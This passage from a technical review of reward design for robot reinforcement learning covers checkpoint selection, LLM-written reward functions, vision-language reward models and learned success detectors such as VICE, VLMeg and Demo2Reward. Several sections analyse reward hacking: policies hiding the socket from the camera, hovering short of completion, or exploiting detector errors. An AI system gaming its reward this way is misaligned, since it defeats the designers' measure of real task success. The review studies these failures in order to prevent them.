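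### The same methods with and without a true stopping rule

In *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching*, Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022) compared their method, SOIL-TDM, with three others on five simulated robots. They ran the comparison twice, choosing the saved policy differently each time. The first time, they used only quantities available without the true reward. For OPOLO, a discriminator method, they used the policy loss and estimated reward. For SOIL-TDM, they used the training loss, which estimates how far the agent's movements are from the expert's. The second time, they used the true reward to decide when to stop.

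Without the true reward to decide when to stop training, results for the two adversarial methods, OPOLO and F-IRL, varied widely. SOIL-TDM matched or beat every other method, except on the humanoid with two or four demonstrations and on a two-legged walker with two demonstrations. When the true reward was used, Boborzi and colleagues describe SOIL-TDM only as competitive or better. Stopping based on the true reward can therefore hide a practical weakness of adversarial methods, whose own losses are a poor guide to when the policy is good.

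Each condition has only three training runs, and the team chose the stopping rules for the competing methods. Its first comparison removes the true reward only from the choice of checkpoint. The team does not explain how it chose SOIL-TDM's discount factor, which is 0.7 on two robots and 0.9 on the others. For FORM, the remaining competing method, the team tried several settings and kept the one that "worked best", but does not say by what measure.

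### Eureka's fitness function

Selection can also apply to the reward function itself. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write reward functions as Python code and a ground-truth measure to choose among them. Each round has four steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward code, and writes 16 reward functions.
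2. PPO trains a separate policy on each function that runs.
3. A fitness function F scores each policy on the real task. For 20 two-handed manipulation tasks, F is a success test.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, along with a summary of how F and each term of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

With five rounds per search and five searches per task, the system tries up to 400 reward functions. It uses F to rank the candidates, to provide part of GPT-4's feedback and to choose which function each search returns, but no policy receives F as its reward during the search.

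Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. To obtain these scores, Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each final reward function, took the highest value of F that each policy reached across ten checkpoints, and averaged the five values. Retraining reduces the effect of lucky runs during the search, but taking each policy's highest checkpoint still inflates the scores somewhat. The expert-written rewards were scored the same way, so this inflation affects the absolute scores more than the comparison.

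In a further experiment, generating 32 functions at once gave worse results than two rounds of 16, so the revisions helped. In another, GPT-4 received only values of F as feedback, without the values of the separate reward terms, and the average normalised score fell by 28.6% on the tasks tested. GPT-4 can identify the best function from F, but the term values help it work out why that function did best.

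Ma and colleagues replaced F with written human feedback to teach a simulated humanoid to run. Most of 20 users preferred the resulting gait to the one from the original search, although it was slower. This version still relied on ground truth, in the form of a person's judgement. Ma and colleagues did not test the automatic search without F.

Several later systems use the true score in the outer loop. For robot navigation, *EvoNav* (2026) gives a language model the raw task metrics for each candidate reward. *MLREF* (2026) runs its whole search three times and keeps the reward function from the best run.

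### Searching without a fitness function

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tests an outer loop without F in a racing game. The goal was to train agents that win races and show good sportsmanship, which is hard to define in code. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions, and five were used to train agents. A vision-language model then compared the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and a person commented on the winner of these comparisons.

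All ten searches with human comments produced a valid agent, meaning one that stayed within limits for collisions and time off the track. Only three of ten did when a language model wrote the comments, and eight did when a person wrote them but each round had only one reward function. Replacing the person therefore reduced the number of valid agents more than removing the choice between candidates, even though the person wrote only one comment per round. The vision-language model judged fairly well, agreeing with human experts on 74% of pairs, compared with 79% agreement among the experts. When it had only video, its agreement with them fell to 63%.

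Results on robot tasks have been better. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the success rate with scores from GPT-5, which watched each policy and rated every subtask from 0 to 1. Across 16 simulated tasks, their system, RDA, had success rates comparable to Eureka's, and it was the only one to solve a charger-plugging task. Its policies also followed instructions more closely, as judged by GPT-4.1. Eureka's humanoid, for example, threw a package that it had been told to push to a target.

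*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests the value of ground truth more directly. It implements 14 such methods in one framework and compares 30 design choices. Only four clearly helped, including ranking candidates by task success. The study also introduces ERA-S, which ranks candidates by the benchmark's own reward, and ERA-U, which is identical except that it uses a vision-language model's rating. Over 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second among the methods compared.

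ERA-U's searches never use the true score, but its design depended on it. The researchers tried 24 configurations on four tasks and stopped when one led RDA by more than 0.2 in benchmark score. The advantage also held on tasks not used in development, so the method, developed with a limited amount of ground truth, works on other tasks without it.

People's visual judgement also has limits. Two of the researchers rated videos for task completion, and their ratings correlated with benchmark scores at 0.78 on Meta-World's manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 on patient-assistance tasks and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. A video may not show how much force a robot applies. The benchmark scores were also unreliable. Nine humanoid policies earned over 75% of the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped while facing backwards earned a comparable reward.

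Some newer systems use a model to define success. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), GPT-6 Astra builds the evaluator and compares the candidates in a Eureka-style search. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) also uses language models to design the metrics. Even if such an evaluator reads exact simulator states, it is not fully independent of the learned parts of the system, because a model was used to define what counts as success.

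### Ranking checkpoints without running the robot

For a policy trained by imitation on a real robot, choosing a checkpoint may be the only step that requires new robot trials. A common shortcut is to keep the checkpoint that best predicts the actions in held-out demonstrations. This can fail because the policy may recover from many small errors, while one large error can ruin an attempt.

Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, also use held-out successful recordings, but adjust for how much precision each moment requires. The method finds similar states in the recordings and measures how much the recorded actions differ there. This sets a threshold η. If the policy's action differs from the recorded one by δ, the score for one type of movement is

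w = exp(−max(δ/η − 1, 0))

Near the socket, where successful actions agree to within 1 mm, a 2 mm deviation scores about 0.37. In open space, where successful actions differ by 10 mm, the same deviation scores 1. RACE combines the scores for different types of movement, multiplies the results from step to step, and averages the running product over the recording. An early mistake therefore lowers the running product at every later step.

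The formula could penalize late mistakes too little. In a 25-step insertion with no other errors, a score of 0.37 on step 5 gives an overall score of about 0.47. The same score on step 24 gives about 0.95, even though an error at the mouth of the socket could prevent insertion.

RACE nevertheless performed well in tests. On eight simulated two-handed tasks, its rankings of the 12 checkpoints from each training run had an average correlation of 0.83 with true success, compared with 0.52 for validation loss. The best checkpoint was among RACE's top three in 75% of runs and its top five in 95%. In another test, Kim and colleagues added noise to a policy in two ways that caused nearly the same average prediction error. Spreading small errors throughout the task reduced success by 4 percentage points, while concentrating larger ones where the robot aligns a box lid reduced it by 40 points. RACE's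 score fell by 1.4% in the first case and 52.7% in the second.

The RACE evaluation also included 1,800 trials on real robots, with two kinds of policy and three tasks for each. RACE's checkpoint rankings agreed with real success for both kinds of policy. For one kind, validation loss ranked the checkpoints in nearly the reverse order.

RACE still uses ground truth, since someone must identify the successful recordings. Tuning its settings would presumably also require some true success rates, to show which settings rank checkpoints best. Settings tuned for each simulated task gave a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.69 for shared settings, and the real-robot tests also used task-specific settings. Kim and colleagues say the chosen checkpoints still need testing on the robot, because the scores do not estimate success rates.

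Similar substitutes can help choose training data. *DataMIL* (2025) compares selecting data by a proxy measure with selecting it by whether the policy's attempts actually succeed. On four simulated tasks, using the proxy lowered success only slightly.

### How much ground truth selection needs

One argument for selecting by the true reward is that it requires far fewer success labels than rewarding every episode. A person could judge a few hundred attempts at the end of a project, but not every attempt in a simulation that runs for 100,000 episodes. On this view, a learned reward still avoids most of the labelling if true success is needed only for selection.

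The number of labels saved depends on the number of candidates and the length of training. Testing ten checkpoints 30 times each, as Kim and colleagues did, takes 300 attempts per task, while testing only RACE's top three would take 90. Zhao and colleagues trained their real robots with 90 episodes per task, so labelling all of those episodes would take fewer labels than testing all ten checkpoints and no more than testing the shortlist.

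Selection also requires at least one good candidate. If all 20 plug-inserting policies hover without inserting the plug, they all score zero true insertions and can't be ranked by that count. A success reward also provides no guidance before the first insertion, but after a single success it can make insertion more frequent within the same run. A laboratory that uses the success check only for selection has to rely on the learned reward to produce a policy that succeeds.

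## Experiments that take the success signal away

Several experiments test whether a learned reward can produce a successful policy by itself. The agent trains without the ground-truth success signal, which researchers use only to evaluate the result. When training fails, they can compare the learned reward's score with what the robot achieved. This comparison helps separate four kinds of failure.

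| Failure | Learned score | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Too little signal | Low | Never finds behaviour that scores clearly higher than the rest |
| Reward hacking | High | Creates images that look like success without doing the task |
| Stopping just short | High | Completes everything except the last step, such as releasing an object |
| No gain on the demonstrator | High | Matches the recordings but does not get better than them |

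Stopping just short of success, as the arm that hovers above the socket does, is a form of reward hacking that can happen even when the reward model is accurate. Most other reward hacking depends on the model giving a wrong score.

### SOLE-R1: scoring progress from video

The strongest case for using a learned reward without a success signal is SOLE-R1, a vision-language model that Schroeder and colleagues trained to score a robot's progress. Agents trained with its scores start with random actions and receive no demonstrations, success labels or true rewards.

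At each step, the model receives the written instruction, the first camera frame, the most recent frames and its own previous score. It writes a short explanation of what has changed and whether the change helps, then outputs a progress score p between −100 and 100. The reward is

r = ψ · clip(p, −c, c)

where c limits the size of the score and ψ scales it. If the robot acts more often than the model scores it, the software fills in the missing rewards by interpolation. The agent never receives the explanation, but writing it improves the score. A version trained to output only the number gave flatter and noisier scores, and often reacted too little to small but decisive changes, such as the fingers closing on an object.

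Schroeder and colleagues tested the reward on 40 tasks, most of them short movements such as closing a drawer, pressing a button or picking up a cube. Six tasks ran on a real robot arm and the rest in four simulated benchmarks. A task counted as solved if the policy succeeded in at least half of its test attempts. Agents solved 24 tasks with rewards from SOLE-R1, seven with GPT-5 and five with Gemini. Other models built to score robot videos, including ReWiND's, led to almost no success outside the Meta-World benchmark.

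Each real-robot run with SOLE-R1 ended after two hours. At about 1,500 actions per hour, that allows roughly 150 attempts of 20 actions each, which is very little practice for a policy that starts out random. The real-robot results are less certain than the simulated ones because each task had only one training run and about ten test attempts.

### The 16 unsolved tasks

On most of the tasks that SOLE-R1 did not solve, both its scores and true success stayed low. The model usually detected the robot's failure, but its scores varied too little, or too randomly, for the agent to learn what to do next. Agents hovered near an object, tapped a handle repeatedly or kept adjusting their grip, and all of these behaviours received about the same low score.

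Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 attempts by hand across the different reward models and sorted the errors by their main cause.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change of state | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Could not tell an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Relied on appearances that usually go with success | 15% | 18% | 20% |
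| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

A button press can begin and end between two frames, and a switch may change only a few pixels. If the learned reward is 40 both before and after the press, it gives the agent no reason to press again. A ground-truth success check would detect the press, but only after the agent had pressed the button by chance.

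The 40-task comparison did not include agents trained on the true success signal, so it does not show how many of the 16 tasks such agents would have solved. In a smaller experiment, the team used SOLE-R1 to steer a pretrained robot policy through a long task in a cluttered scene. The success rate rose from 2% to a median of 12%, while steering by a sparse reward failed entirely. When successes are this rare, a learned reward can be more useful than a correct signal that almost never changes.

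### Hovering near the object and hiding the failure

With GPT-5 and Gemini as reward models, policies that failed the task often received high scores. The models counted a blocked view as a lifted object, or a gripper near an object as a grasp, and the agents learned to produce those views.

Hovering and hiding the failure from the camera were also more common with the version of SOLE-R1 that Schroeder and colleagues trained only on expert recordings and reversed clips. A reversed recording shows an object moving away from its goal, but not a gripper closing beside a handle and missing it.

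The full training set included such misses. In simulation, the team inserted random actions into expert demonstrations, then either ended the attempt or guided the robot back to the expert's path. They spread the examples evenly over the stages of each task, which for pick-and-place ranged from never approaching the object to placing it. Some examples therefore showed a robot completing most of the task and then dropping the object.

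*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) measured the value of failed attempts more directly. Its model learns progress scores from successful recordings and also learns to pick the better of two attempts. On robots and scenes outside the training data, a version trained on progress alone gave successful attempts final scores only 0.08 higher than failed ones on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A gap that small gives an agent little to gain from the last step of a task. Adding comparisons raised the gap to 0.24, and including failed attempts in those comparisons raised it to 0.32.

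### Ground truth in SOLE-R1's training labels

SOLE-R1's agents learn without a success signal, but the reward model itself learned from the true state of a simulator. Of about 1.24 million progress examples in its training data, 82% came from the simulator RoboCasa. For these, the software combined two exact distances:

y = (1 − β) × (distance from gripper to object) + β × (distance from object to goal)

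The weight β differed between tasks, and the team tuned it. The progress label is

v = (largest y − current y) / (largest y − smallest y)

Suppose β is 0.5, the gripper starts 10 cm from the object and the object starts 20 cm from its goal. Then y starts at 15 and reaches 0 when the gripper has carried the object to the goal. Grasping the object lowers y to 10, for a label of 0.33. Holding it 2 cm short of the goal lowers y to 1, for a label of 0.93. For a failed attempt, the smallest y has to come from the expert's completed version, because otherwise the attempt's closest approach would get a label of 1.

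The simulator's measurements were also used to draft each written explanation, such as a statement that the gripper had moved closer while the object stayed still. After training on these examples, the model was trained further with reinforcement learning, using a dense ground-truth reward that was higher the closer the model's score was to the label. This model later supplied the agents' reward.

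The remaining 18% of the progress examples came from real recordings, which had no simulator state. Their labels were based on frame order, which assumes that someone had chosen successful recordings. Ground truth may also have influenced the reward formula, since the team tested potential-based shaping before choosing the absolute score.

This dependence is weaker than that of DrS, which needs a simulator's stage tests for every new object. Schroeder and colleagues computed their labels once, in a simulator that they did not use for the 40 tasks, and a new task needed only a written instruction. However, the labels covered skills similar to those in the 40 tasks, including opening drawers, moving objects and switching on appliances. Versions of the model trained on more task types went on to solve more of the tests.

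### Policies that already succeed sometimes

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned reward with a person's judgment on the same real-robot tasks. The model scores a video of a whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (complete success). Most of its training data came from recordings of successful attempts. The team created failure examples by cutting recordings short or pairing them with instructions the robot had not fulfilled.

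The experiment began with a policy trained on demonstrations, which succeeded in 5% of attempts at moving a toy monkey onto a towel and 10% at opening a drawer. The team then trained three versions of it further with DSRL, which adjusts a policy's input noise. The first version received a reward of 1 when a person judged the attempt successful and 0 otherwise. The second received a score from RoboReward, and the third received one from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model for robotics.

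Liang and colleagues ran a similar comparison between RoboReward and Robometer, also with DSRL, but did not include a version trained on human verdicts. The table combines both sets of results. Each number comes from 20 test attempts.

| Task | Before practice | Human verdict | RoboReward | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the monkey | 5% | 75% | 50% | 10% | – |
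| Open the drawer | 10% | 90% | 80% | 45% | – |
| One-stage task | 20% | – | 55% | – | 85% |
| Two-stage task | 20% | – | 20% | – | 70% |

RoboReward captured much of the benefit of human verdicts. Human verdicts still did better, as expected, but the remaining gaps could be due to chance. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good policies would show a gap at least this large about 19% of the time on the monkey task and 66% of the time on the drawer task. Training lasted 6,000 steps with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the person had to judge at least 86 attempts for each task.

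Gemini's errors can reward an agent for stopping just short of completing a task. In one attempt, the robot held the monkey above the towel without putting it down, and Gemini gave it 5 out of 5. Gemini also gave a 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed, and only a 2 to one that opened it. When Lee and colleagues asked Gemini to describe the failed drawer attempt, it described a firm grasp on the handle and a pull that had not taken place.

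In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object. The software counted this as success and ended the attempt, which reinforced the mistake. This comparison used scores from the smaller of the two RoboReward models both to guide the robot and to detect success. The model was trained to score finished attempts, so the test may understate how well it works in its intended role.

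The results for untrained agents were much weaker. In the 40-task comparison, agents trained with Robometer and RoboReward succeeded more than 40% of the time on only a few tasks, all in Meta-World. Liu and colleagues also trained agents from scratch with both models on 12 Meta-World tasks. Several of the learned rewards they compared worked fairly well for closing a door or a drawer, but much less well when the robot had to handle objects precisely.

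A policy that already succeeds in 5% or 20% of attempts gives the reward model some real successes to score, and its failures tend to resemble the recordings the model learned from. An untrained agent moves in ways that few recordings show and may practise for a long time without succeeding, so the model has to guide it through unfamiliar states.

### The same reward with and without a success term

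The cleanest test would train two agents on the same learned reward, add a true success reward for only one, and keep everything else the same, including when episodes end. Kinose and Taniguchi's throwing and striking experiments came close to this in 2019. In more recent work, agents no longer succeeded reliably when the GPT-4o progress function was their only reward, but that experiment also replaced potential-based shaping with raw progress.

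Liu and colleagues removed only the success term, although theirs came from a model. Their full reward at each step is

r = r_explore + λR

The exploration term r_explore is higher when the camera image resembles a generated video of an expert. Every step of an attempt receives the same R, which is 1 if a vision-language model judges the attempt successful and 0 otherwise. The team set λ to 10.

Without the success term, agents could earn high rewards by copying the expert's arm movements while failing to move the object. The exploration term barely distinguished a successful attempt from a failed one in which the arm moved almost identically. The success term did distinguish them, because it depended on the state of the object. Removing the exploration term instead left a success signal that was too sparse for efficient learning. The full reward worked best in tests on six Meta-World tasks.

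The team also varied the weight of the success term on two tasks and published learning curves for these comparisons.

| Weight λ | Open a tap | Slide a plate sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned poorly | Learned more slowly |
| 10 | Strong and stable | Strong and stable |
| 50 | Learned well | Unstable and much worse |

On both tasks, the exploration reward dominated because the success term was weak. The results support judging the outcome separately from the movement, but they do not measure the value of a ground-truth success signal, since both versions learned without one.

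Copying the expert's movements also limits how good a policy can become. SQIL, for example, gives no reward for a faster route that the demonstrator never took. Learned rewards that score the outcome avoid this limit. With RoboReward, a policy that started from imitation improved from 5% to 50% success at moving the monkey.

Liang and colleagues compared Robometer's learned reward with a sparse reward in two experiments. In the first, on two simulated tasks, agents with Robometer's reward needed a quarter to half as much practice as agents with only the sparse reward. The team chose tasks where the sparse reward eventually led to almost 100% success, so this experiment compared how fast the agents learned. In the second, policies learned from a fixed set of good and poor recordings on a real arm. Those trained with Robometer's reward succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as those trained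 with the best alternative, which was either RoboReward or the sparse reward. For each reward, the team tried three discount factors and reported the best checkpoint, so they still used true success to select the policies.

### Why agents find a reward model's mistakes

The Pong agent's reward model learned only from comparisons collected at the start of training, and the agent ended up playing endless volleys without trying to score. This can happen when a reward model stops learning before the agent does.

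An untrained Pong agent loses most points, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few scored ones. A model trained on them could learn that losing a point is bad without learning that scoring one is good. That would be enough to rank the early clips, but once the agent could return every ball, the model would give no more reward for winning the point than for continuing the rally. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* attributes the failure to this change in the states the agent visits, which meant the model captured only part of the true reward.

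The same problem can be written as a formula. Let e(s) be the size of the model's error in state s, ρ_D(s) the share of the training data that shows this state, and ρ_π(s) the share of the agent's time spent there. If the data include every state that the agent visits, the average error during training is

Σ ρ_π(s) e(s) = Σ ρ_D(s) · [ρ_π(s)/ρ_D(s)] · e(s)

If the agent visits a state 100 times as often as it appears in the data, an error in that state counts 100 times as much as it did in the data. If the state never appears in the data, the data don't limit how large the error there can be.

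Reinforcement learning also pushes the agent toward behavior that the reward model scores too highly. Suppose a reward model correctly gives low scores to 990 of 1,000 failed plug insertions. In the other ten, the gripper hides the socket from the camera and the model gives a score of 0.95. The model is 99% accurate on this sample, but the ten mistaken scores are the highest, so training makes hiding the socket more common. If the agent eventually does this in 90% of its attempts and the model scores the rest correctly, the model's accuracy falls to 10%, although its weights have not changed.

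Accuracy on held-out recordings can still help researchers choose a reward model. Lee and colleagues tested reward models of varying accuracy on three simulated tasks and found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy and the success of the policies trained with it. Those policies had already learned from demonstrations, so their behaviour probably stayed closer to the recordings than an untrained agent's would.

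SOLE-R1, RoboReward and Robometer stayed fixed while their agents practised, so their training had to cover likely failures in advance. Preference learning usually collects comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour, which lets a person rate a new trick poorly after the agent finds it. The rate of comparisons falls as training continues, roughly halving when the agent's practice time doubles, but the person must keep comparing behaviour for as long as the agent keeps finding new behaviour.

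## Replacing the ground truth with a learned success detector

A learned model can also replace the ground-truth success check. The model scores an image or video of the scene, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if the score exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The learning algorithm otherwise stays the same, but the agent now learns from the model's mistakes as readily as from true successes.

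### Five minutes of labelled images

HIL-SERL, which trains real robots with human corrections, detects success with an image classifier in nearly all of its tasks. A person steers the robot through the task and presses a button when it is complete. The software labels the images of the completed task 1 and all others 0. Luo and colleagues typically collected 200 success images and 1,000 others, about ten attempts' worth, in around five minutes. They added two new layers to a small pretrained image network and trained the resulting network for 100 iterations.

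Classifier accuracy on evaluation images ranged from 95% to 99%, depending on the task. For some tasks, the team also recorded images that the classifier was likely to get wrong, such as near misses that looked like successes, and added them with the correct labels. Policies trained with these classifiers reached 100% success. For the task of whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, a person judged every episode instead of a classifier. Training took 10,000 steps at 20 steps per episode, so the person judged about 500 episodes.

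Accuracy per image can make a detector look safer than it is. An insertion attempt lasts up to 100 images. If a classifier wrongly accepted 2% of unfinished images at random, 87% of failed attempts would contain at least one false success. Neighbouring images tend to produce the same error, so the real figure would be lower. A common safeguard is to require several acceptances in a row. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) requires a score above 0.95 on two consecutive images. If errors were random, this would cut the 87% to about 4%.

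### When one episode in a hundred succeeds

Even a low error rate per episode causes trouble when success is rare. Let p be the policy's true success rate, a the share of successes that the detector accepts, and b the share of failures that it accepts. Then

share of rewards that are real = ap / [ap + b(1 − p)]

Suppose 1% of episodes succeed, and the detector rewards 95% of successes and 2% of failures. Out of 10,000 episodes, it rewards 95 of the 100 successes and 198 of the 9,900 failures, so only 32% of the 293 rewarded episodes are real successes.

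| True success rate | Real rewards if b = 2% | Real rewards if b = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 49% |
| 1% | 32% | 91% |
| 10% | 84% | 99% |
| 50% | 98% | 99.9% |

The same detector is therefore much more reliable for a policy that already succeeds half the time than for one starting from scratch. Demonstrations and corrections raise the success rate early in training, which may be one reason HIL-SERL works with classifiers that are 95% accurate.

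### Errors that a policy can repeat

If the error rates stayed fixed, training could still find the right policy. The average reward per episode would be

b + (a − b)p = 0.02 + 0.93p

which rises with the true success rate. False rewards would add noise and slow learning, but the best policy would still be the one that succeeds most often.

In practice, b depends on what the policy does, as with the gripper that learns to hide the socket from the camera. If all 198 false rewards come from episodes where the gripper hides the socket, a policy that always hides it earns 1 per episode, while one that always inserts the plug earns 0.95. Hiding the socket is also initially twice as common as inserting the plug among rewarded episodes, so training reinforces it more often.

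False successes can also come earlier than real ones, because the plug passes close to the socket before it goes in. With γ = 0.97, the value HIL-SERL used for inserting a memory card, a false success that ends the episode on step 10 gives a return of 0.76, compared with 0.48 for a real insertion on step 25. The agent would then prefer the false success even if the detector never missed a real one.

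### VICE: the agent's own states as failures

The most direct remedy is to keep training the classifier on states the agent visits. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, which needs examples of success but no demonstrations of how to achieve it. After each round of practice, VICE trains a discriminator to distinguish the success examples from the states the agent has just visited. The policy then learns from the updated reward.

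Suppose the classifier is trained on equal numbers of success examples and agent states, and the agent spends 20% of its time hovering above the socket. No success example shows hovering, so the best classifier gives it a score of 0 / (0 + 0.2) = 0. If the agent instead spends 20% of its time with the plug fully inserted, and every success example shows that state, the score is 1 / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.83. Even if the agent spent all its time there, the score would fall only to 0.5. So the agent can't settle on a false success for long, provided the classifier can tell the two states apart.

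Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier, whose negative examples came from a random policy, and with a true reward of 1 inside the goal region. A simulated four-legged robot that started 3 m from its goal ended 0.64 m away with VICE, 1.61 m with the true reward and 2.71 m with the fixed classifier. VICE also beat the true reward at pushing an object, but not in a maze. VICE had less information about success than the true reward, but its scores rose as the agent approached the goal, which guided exploration. The experiments required between 500 and 10,000 success examples per task.

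VICE labels even the agent's real successes as failures, so a success that looks unlike the original examples gets a low score. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) addressed this with VICE-RAQ, which occasionally shows a person an image and asks whether the task is complete. It picks the image with the highest success score since the last question, because the agent seeks high-scoring states and a false success there would do the most harm. VICE-RAQ adds the image to the success examples if the person says yes, and otherwise changes nothing, since the image already counts as a failure.

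On a real robot arm, each task started with 80 success images, and the person answered 25 to 75 questions, covering less than 1% of the steps. The table gives success over ten trials. The third column gives results for questions without VICE's automatic negatives.

| Task | VICE-RAQ | Questions only | VICE only | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
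| Drape a cloth over a box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Training took between 90 minutes and four hours. The fixed classifier failed on every task, although HIL-SERL later trained perfect policies with fixed classifiers. HIL-SERL also used demonstrations, human corrections and deliberately collected near misses, so its agents had less opportunity to reach states absent from the classifier's training data. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used VICE in a system that practises without anyone resetting the scene.

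### A detector that goes out of date

A detector can also fail when the scene changes. In EvoHIL, Zhang and colleagues changed the scene twice while a robot learned to push candy and to stow a medicine box. They measured how well each classifier agreed with a person's button presses, using equal numbers of confirmed and unconfirmed images. Agreement for a fixed classifier fell to about 46% on the first task and 40% on the second, worse than guessing. A classifier that kept learning from the button presses ended at about 96% and 91%.

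EvoHIL labels an image a success only if a person confirms it with a button press, and provisionally labels every other image a failure. It never uses the classifier's own positive predictions as training labels, because one confident mistake could then become a training example and make the next mistake more likely. However, the classifier learns to reject some real successes that nobody confirmed, so its agreement with the button presses can differ from its accuracy.

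Under changed lighting, the full system succeeded in 93% of attempts at pushing candy and 73% at stowing the box. Without the classifier updates, the success rates were 70% and 47%, respectively. These figures come from one selected policy per version.

### VLMeg: one question per episode

VLMeg, the method of Liu and colleagues, replaces the purpose-built classifier with GPT-5.5, a general vision-language model. Most of the method serves to choose a picture that the model can judge reliably. Each episode has five steps:

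1. A video generator, adapted to three to five expert recordings of the task, receives the first camera image and produces a video of the task succeeding from that starting position.
2. A small image encoder compares each new camera image with the late frames of the generated video. If any similarity reaches 0.95, the episode qualifies for judgment.
3. After a qualifying episode ends, the software selects the camera image most similar to those frames.
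4. GPT-5.5 receives the first image, the last generated frame, the selected image and a written description of the task. It answers 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise.
5. Every step of the episode receives that verdict with a weight of 10, plus an exploration reward. Episodes that did not qualify get a verdict of 0 without a query.

The exploration reward has two parts. The first rewards the robot for becoming more similar to a target frame in the generated video, and the target moves to a later frame once the robot gets close. The second rewards the robot for matching a later frame than any it has matched before in that episode. Together they lead the robot towards states where the success detector's verdict can affect its reward.

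Two small tests explain the design. The tap test, in which reference frames raised accuracy from 42% to 100%, used only 20 images, half of them successes. (The main text describes the task as closing the tap and the appendix as opening it.) In the second test, which used images where the arm's pose differed from the expert's, the model accepted only 20% of real successes and the same share of failures, so a positive verdict carried no information about whether the robot had succeeded.

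The gate avoids such images but limits what the agent can learn. If a robot completes the task in an unusual final pose, the detector may never evaluate the attempt, or may misclassify it. The tests are also too small to establish a low error rate. Correctly rejecting ten failures out of ten is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a detector that accepts up to 26% of failures.

In training, VLMeg outperformed five other systems based on vision-language models on all 12 simulated Meta-World tasks, with the clearest lead on tasks that require precise contact. Replacing the gate with a query about the final image of every episode made the verdicts less accurate and the policy less successful, and used more queries. Replacing GPT-5.5 with a smaller open model led to much worse policies.

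The three real-robot tasks were closing a drawer, putting an apple on a plate and stacking cubes. Each policy trained for 30,000 steps using HIL-SERL's algorithm. With VLMeg, success rose steadily and people intervened less and less, while a robot trained with RoboReward's scores kept needing help. The interventions also contributed to VLMeg's results because they brought the robot into states that resembled the generated video, which made a positive verdict more likely. Liu and colleagues did not train a comparison policy on the true reward, so their results don't show how much performance is lost by using the learned verdict instead.

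### Demo2Reward: rewriting the question

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. Their method, Demo2Reward, leaves the vision-language model unchanged and searches for a better text instruction before the robot starts to practise.

The search begins with three demonstrations in simulation, or ten on the real robot, with a label at every step for whether the task is already complete. The software cuts each demonstration into clips that end at successive steps, and the model judges them all. A second model then reads the current instruction, its error rates and five clips that it got wrong, and writes a new version. The software keeps the new version if it improves the score

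share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted

A rise of one percentage point in the false-success rate therefore lowers the score as much as missing every real success. An instruction that rejects everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and searches that reached such an instruction rarely went on to find a better one. The team ran ten searches per task and kept the best result.

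| Task | Successes accepted, before → after | Failures accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |
| Put a round nut on a peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |

These rates come from the same clips that guided the search. All the failures are moments from successful demonstrations before the task was finished, so none shows the kind of failure a practising agent might discover. Some instructions also depend on details of the simulator. The one for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a green dot near the spout, which is probably the simulator's marker for the goal.

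The new instructions nevertheless led to better policies. When the task was to put a round nut on its peg, agents trained with the original instruction collected more and more reward but never succeeded in any of five runs. Demo2Reward raised success rates by up to 40% across four Meta-World tasks, and on the mug task it performed almost as well as the true reward. On a real robot that puts a lid on a pot, it matched a reward based on the gripper's measured position. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

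The square nut gives the clearest evidence that false successes do more harm than missed ones, because they teach the wrong behaviour rather than just delaying learning. The final instruction missed 93.3% of success clips, yet it produced a better policy than the original, which missed fewer but accepted 1.4% of failures. The miss rate may have been lower during practice, when the model judged only complete episodes, because the instruction requires the gripper to have released the nut. The learner also had labelled successes in its demonstrations, so it did not depend entirely on the detector for rewarded examples.

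### The ground truth that remains

Liu and colleagues describe VLMeg as learning without any ground-truth reward. This is accurate for the reward during practice, but each of these systems still receives information about true success in some other form.

| System | Task-specific examples | Human verdicts during practice |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | About 200 success images and 1,000 others | None, except for Jenga |
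| VICE | 500–10,000 success states | None |
| VICE-RAQ | 80 success images | 25–75 |
| EvoHIL | 20–30 demonstrations and a starting classifier | Throughout |
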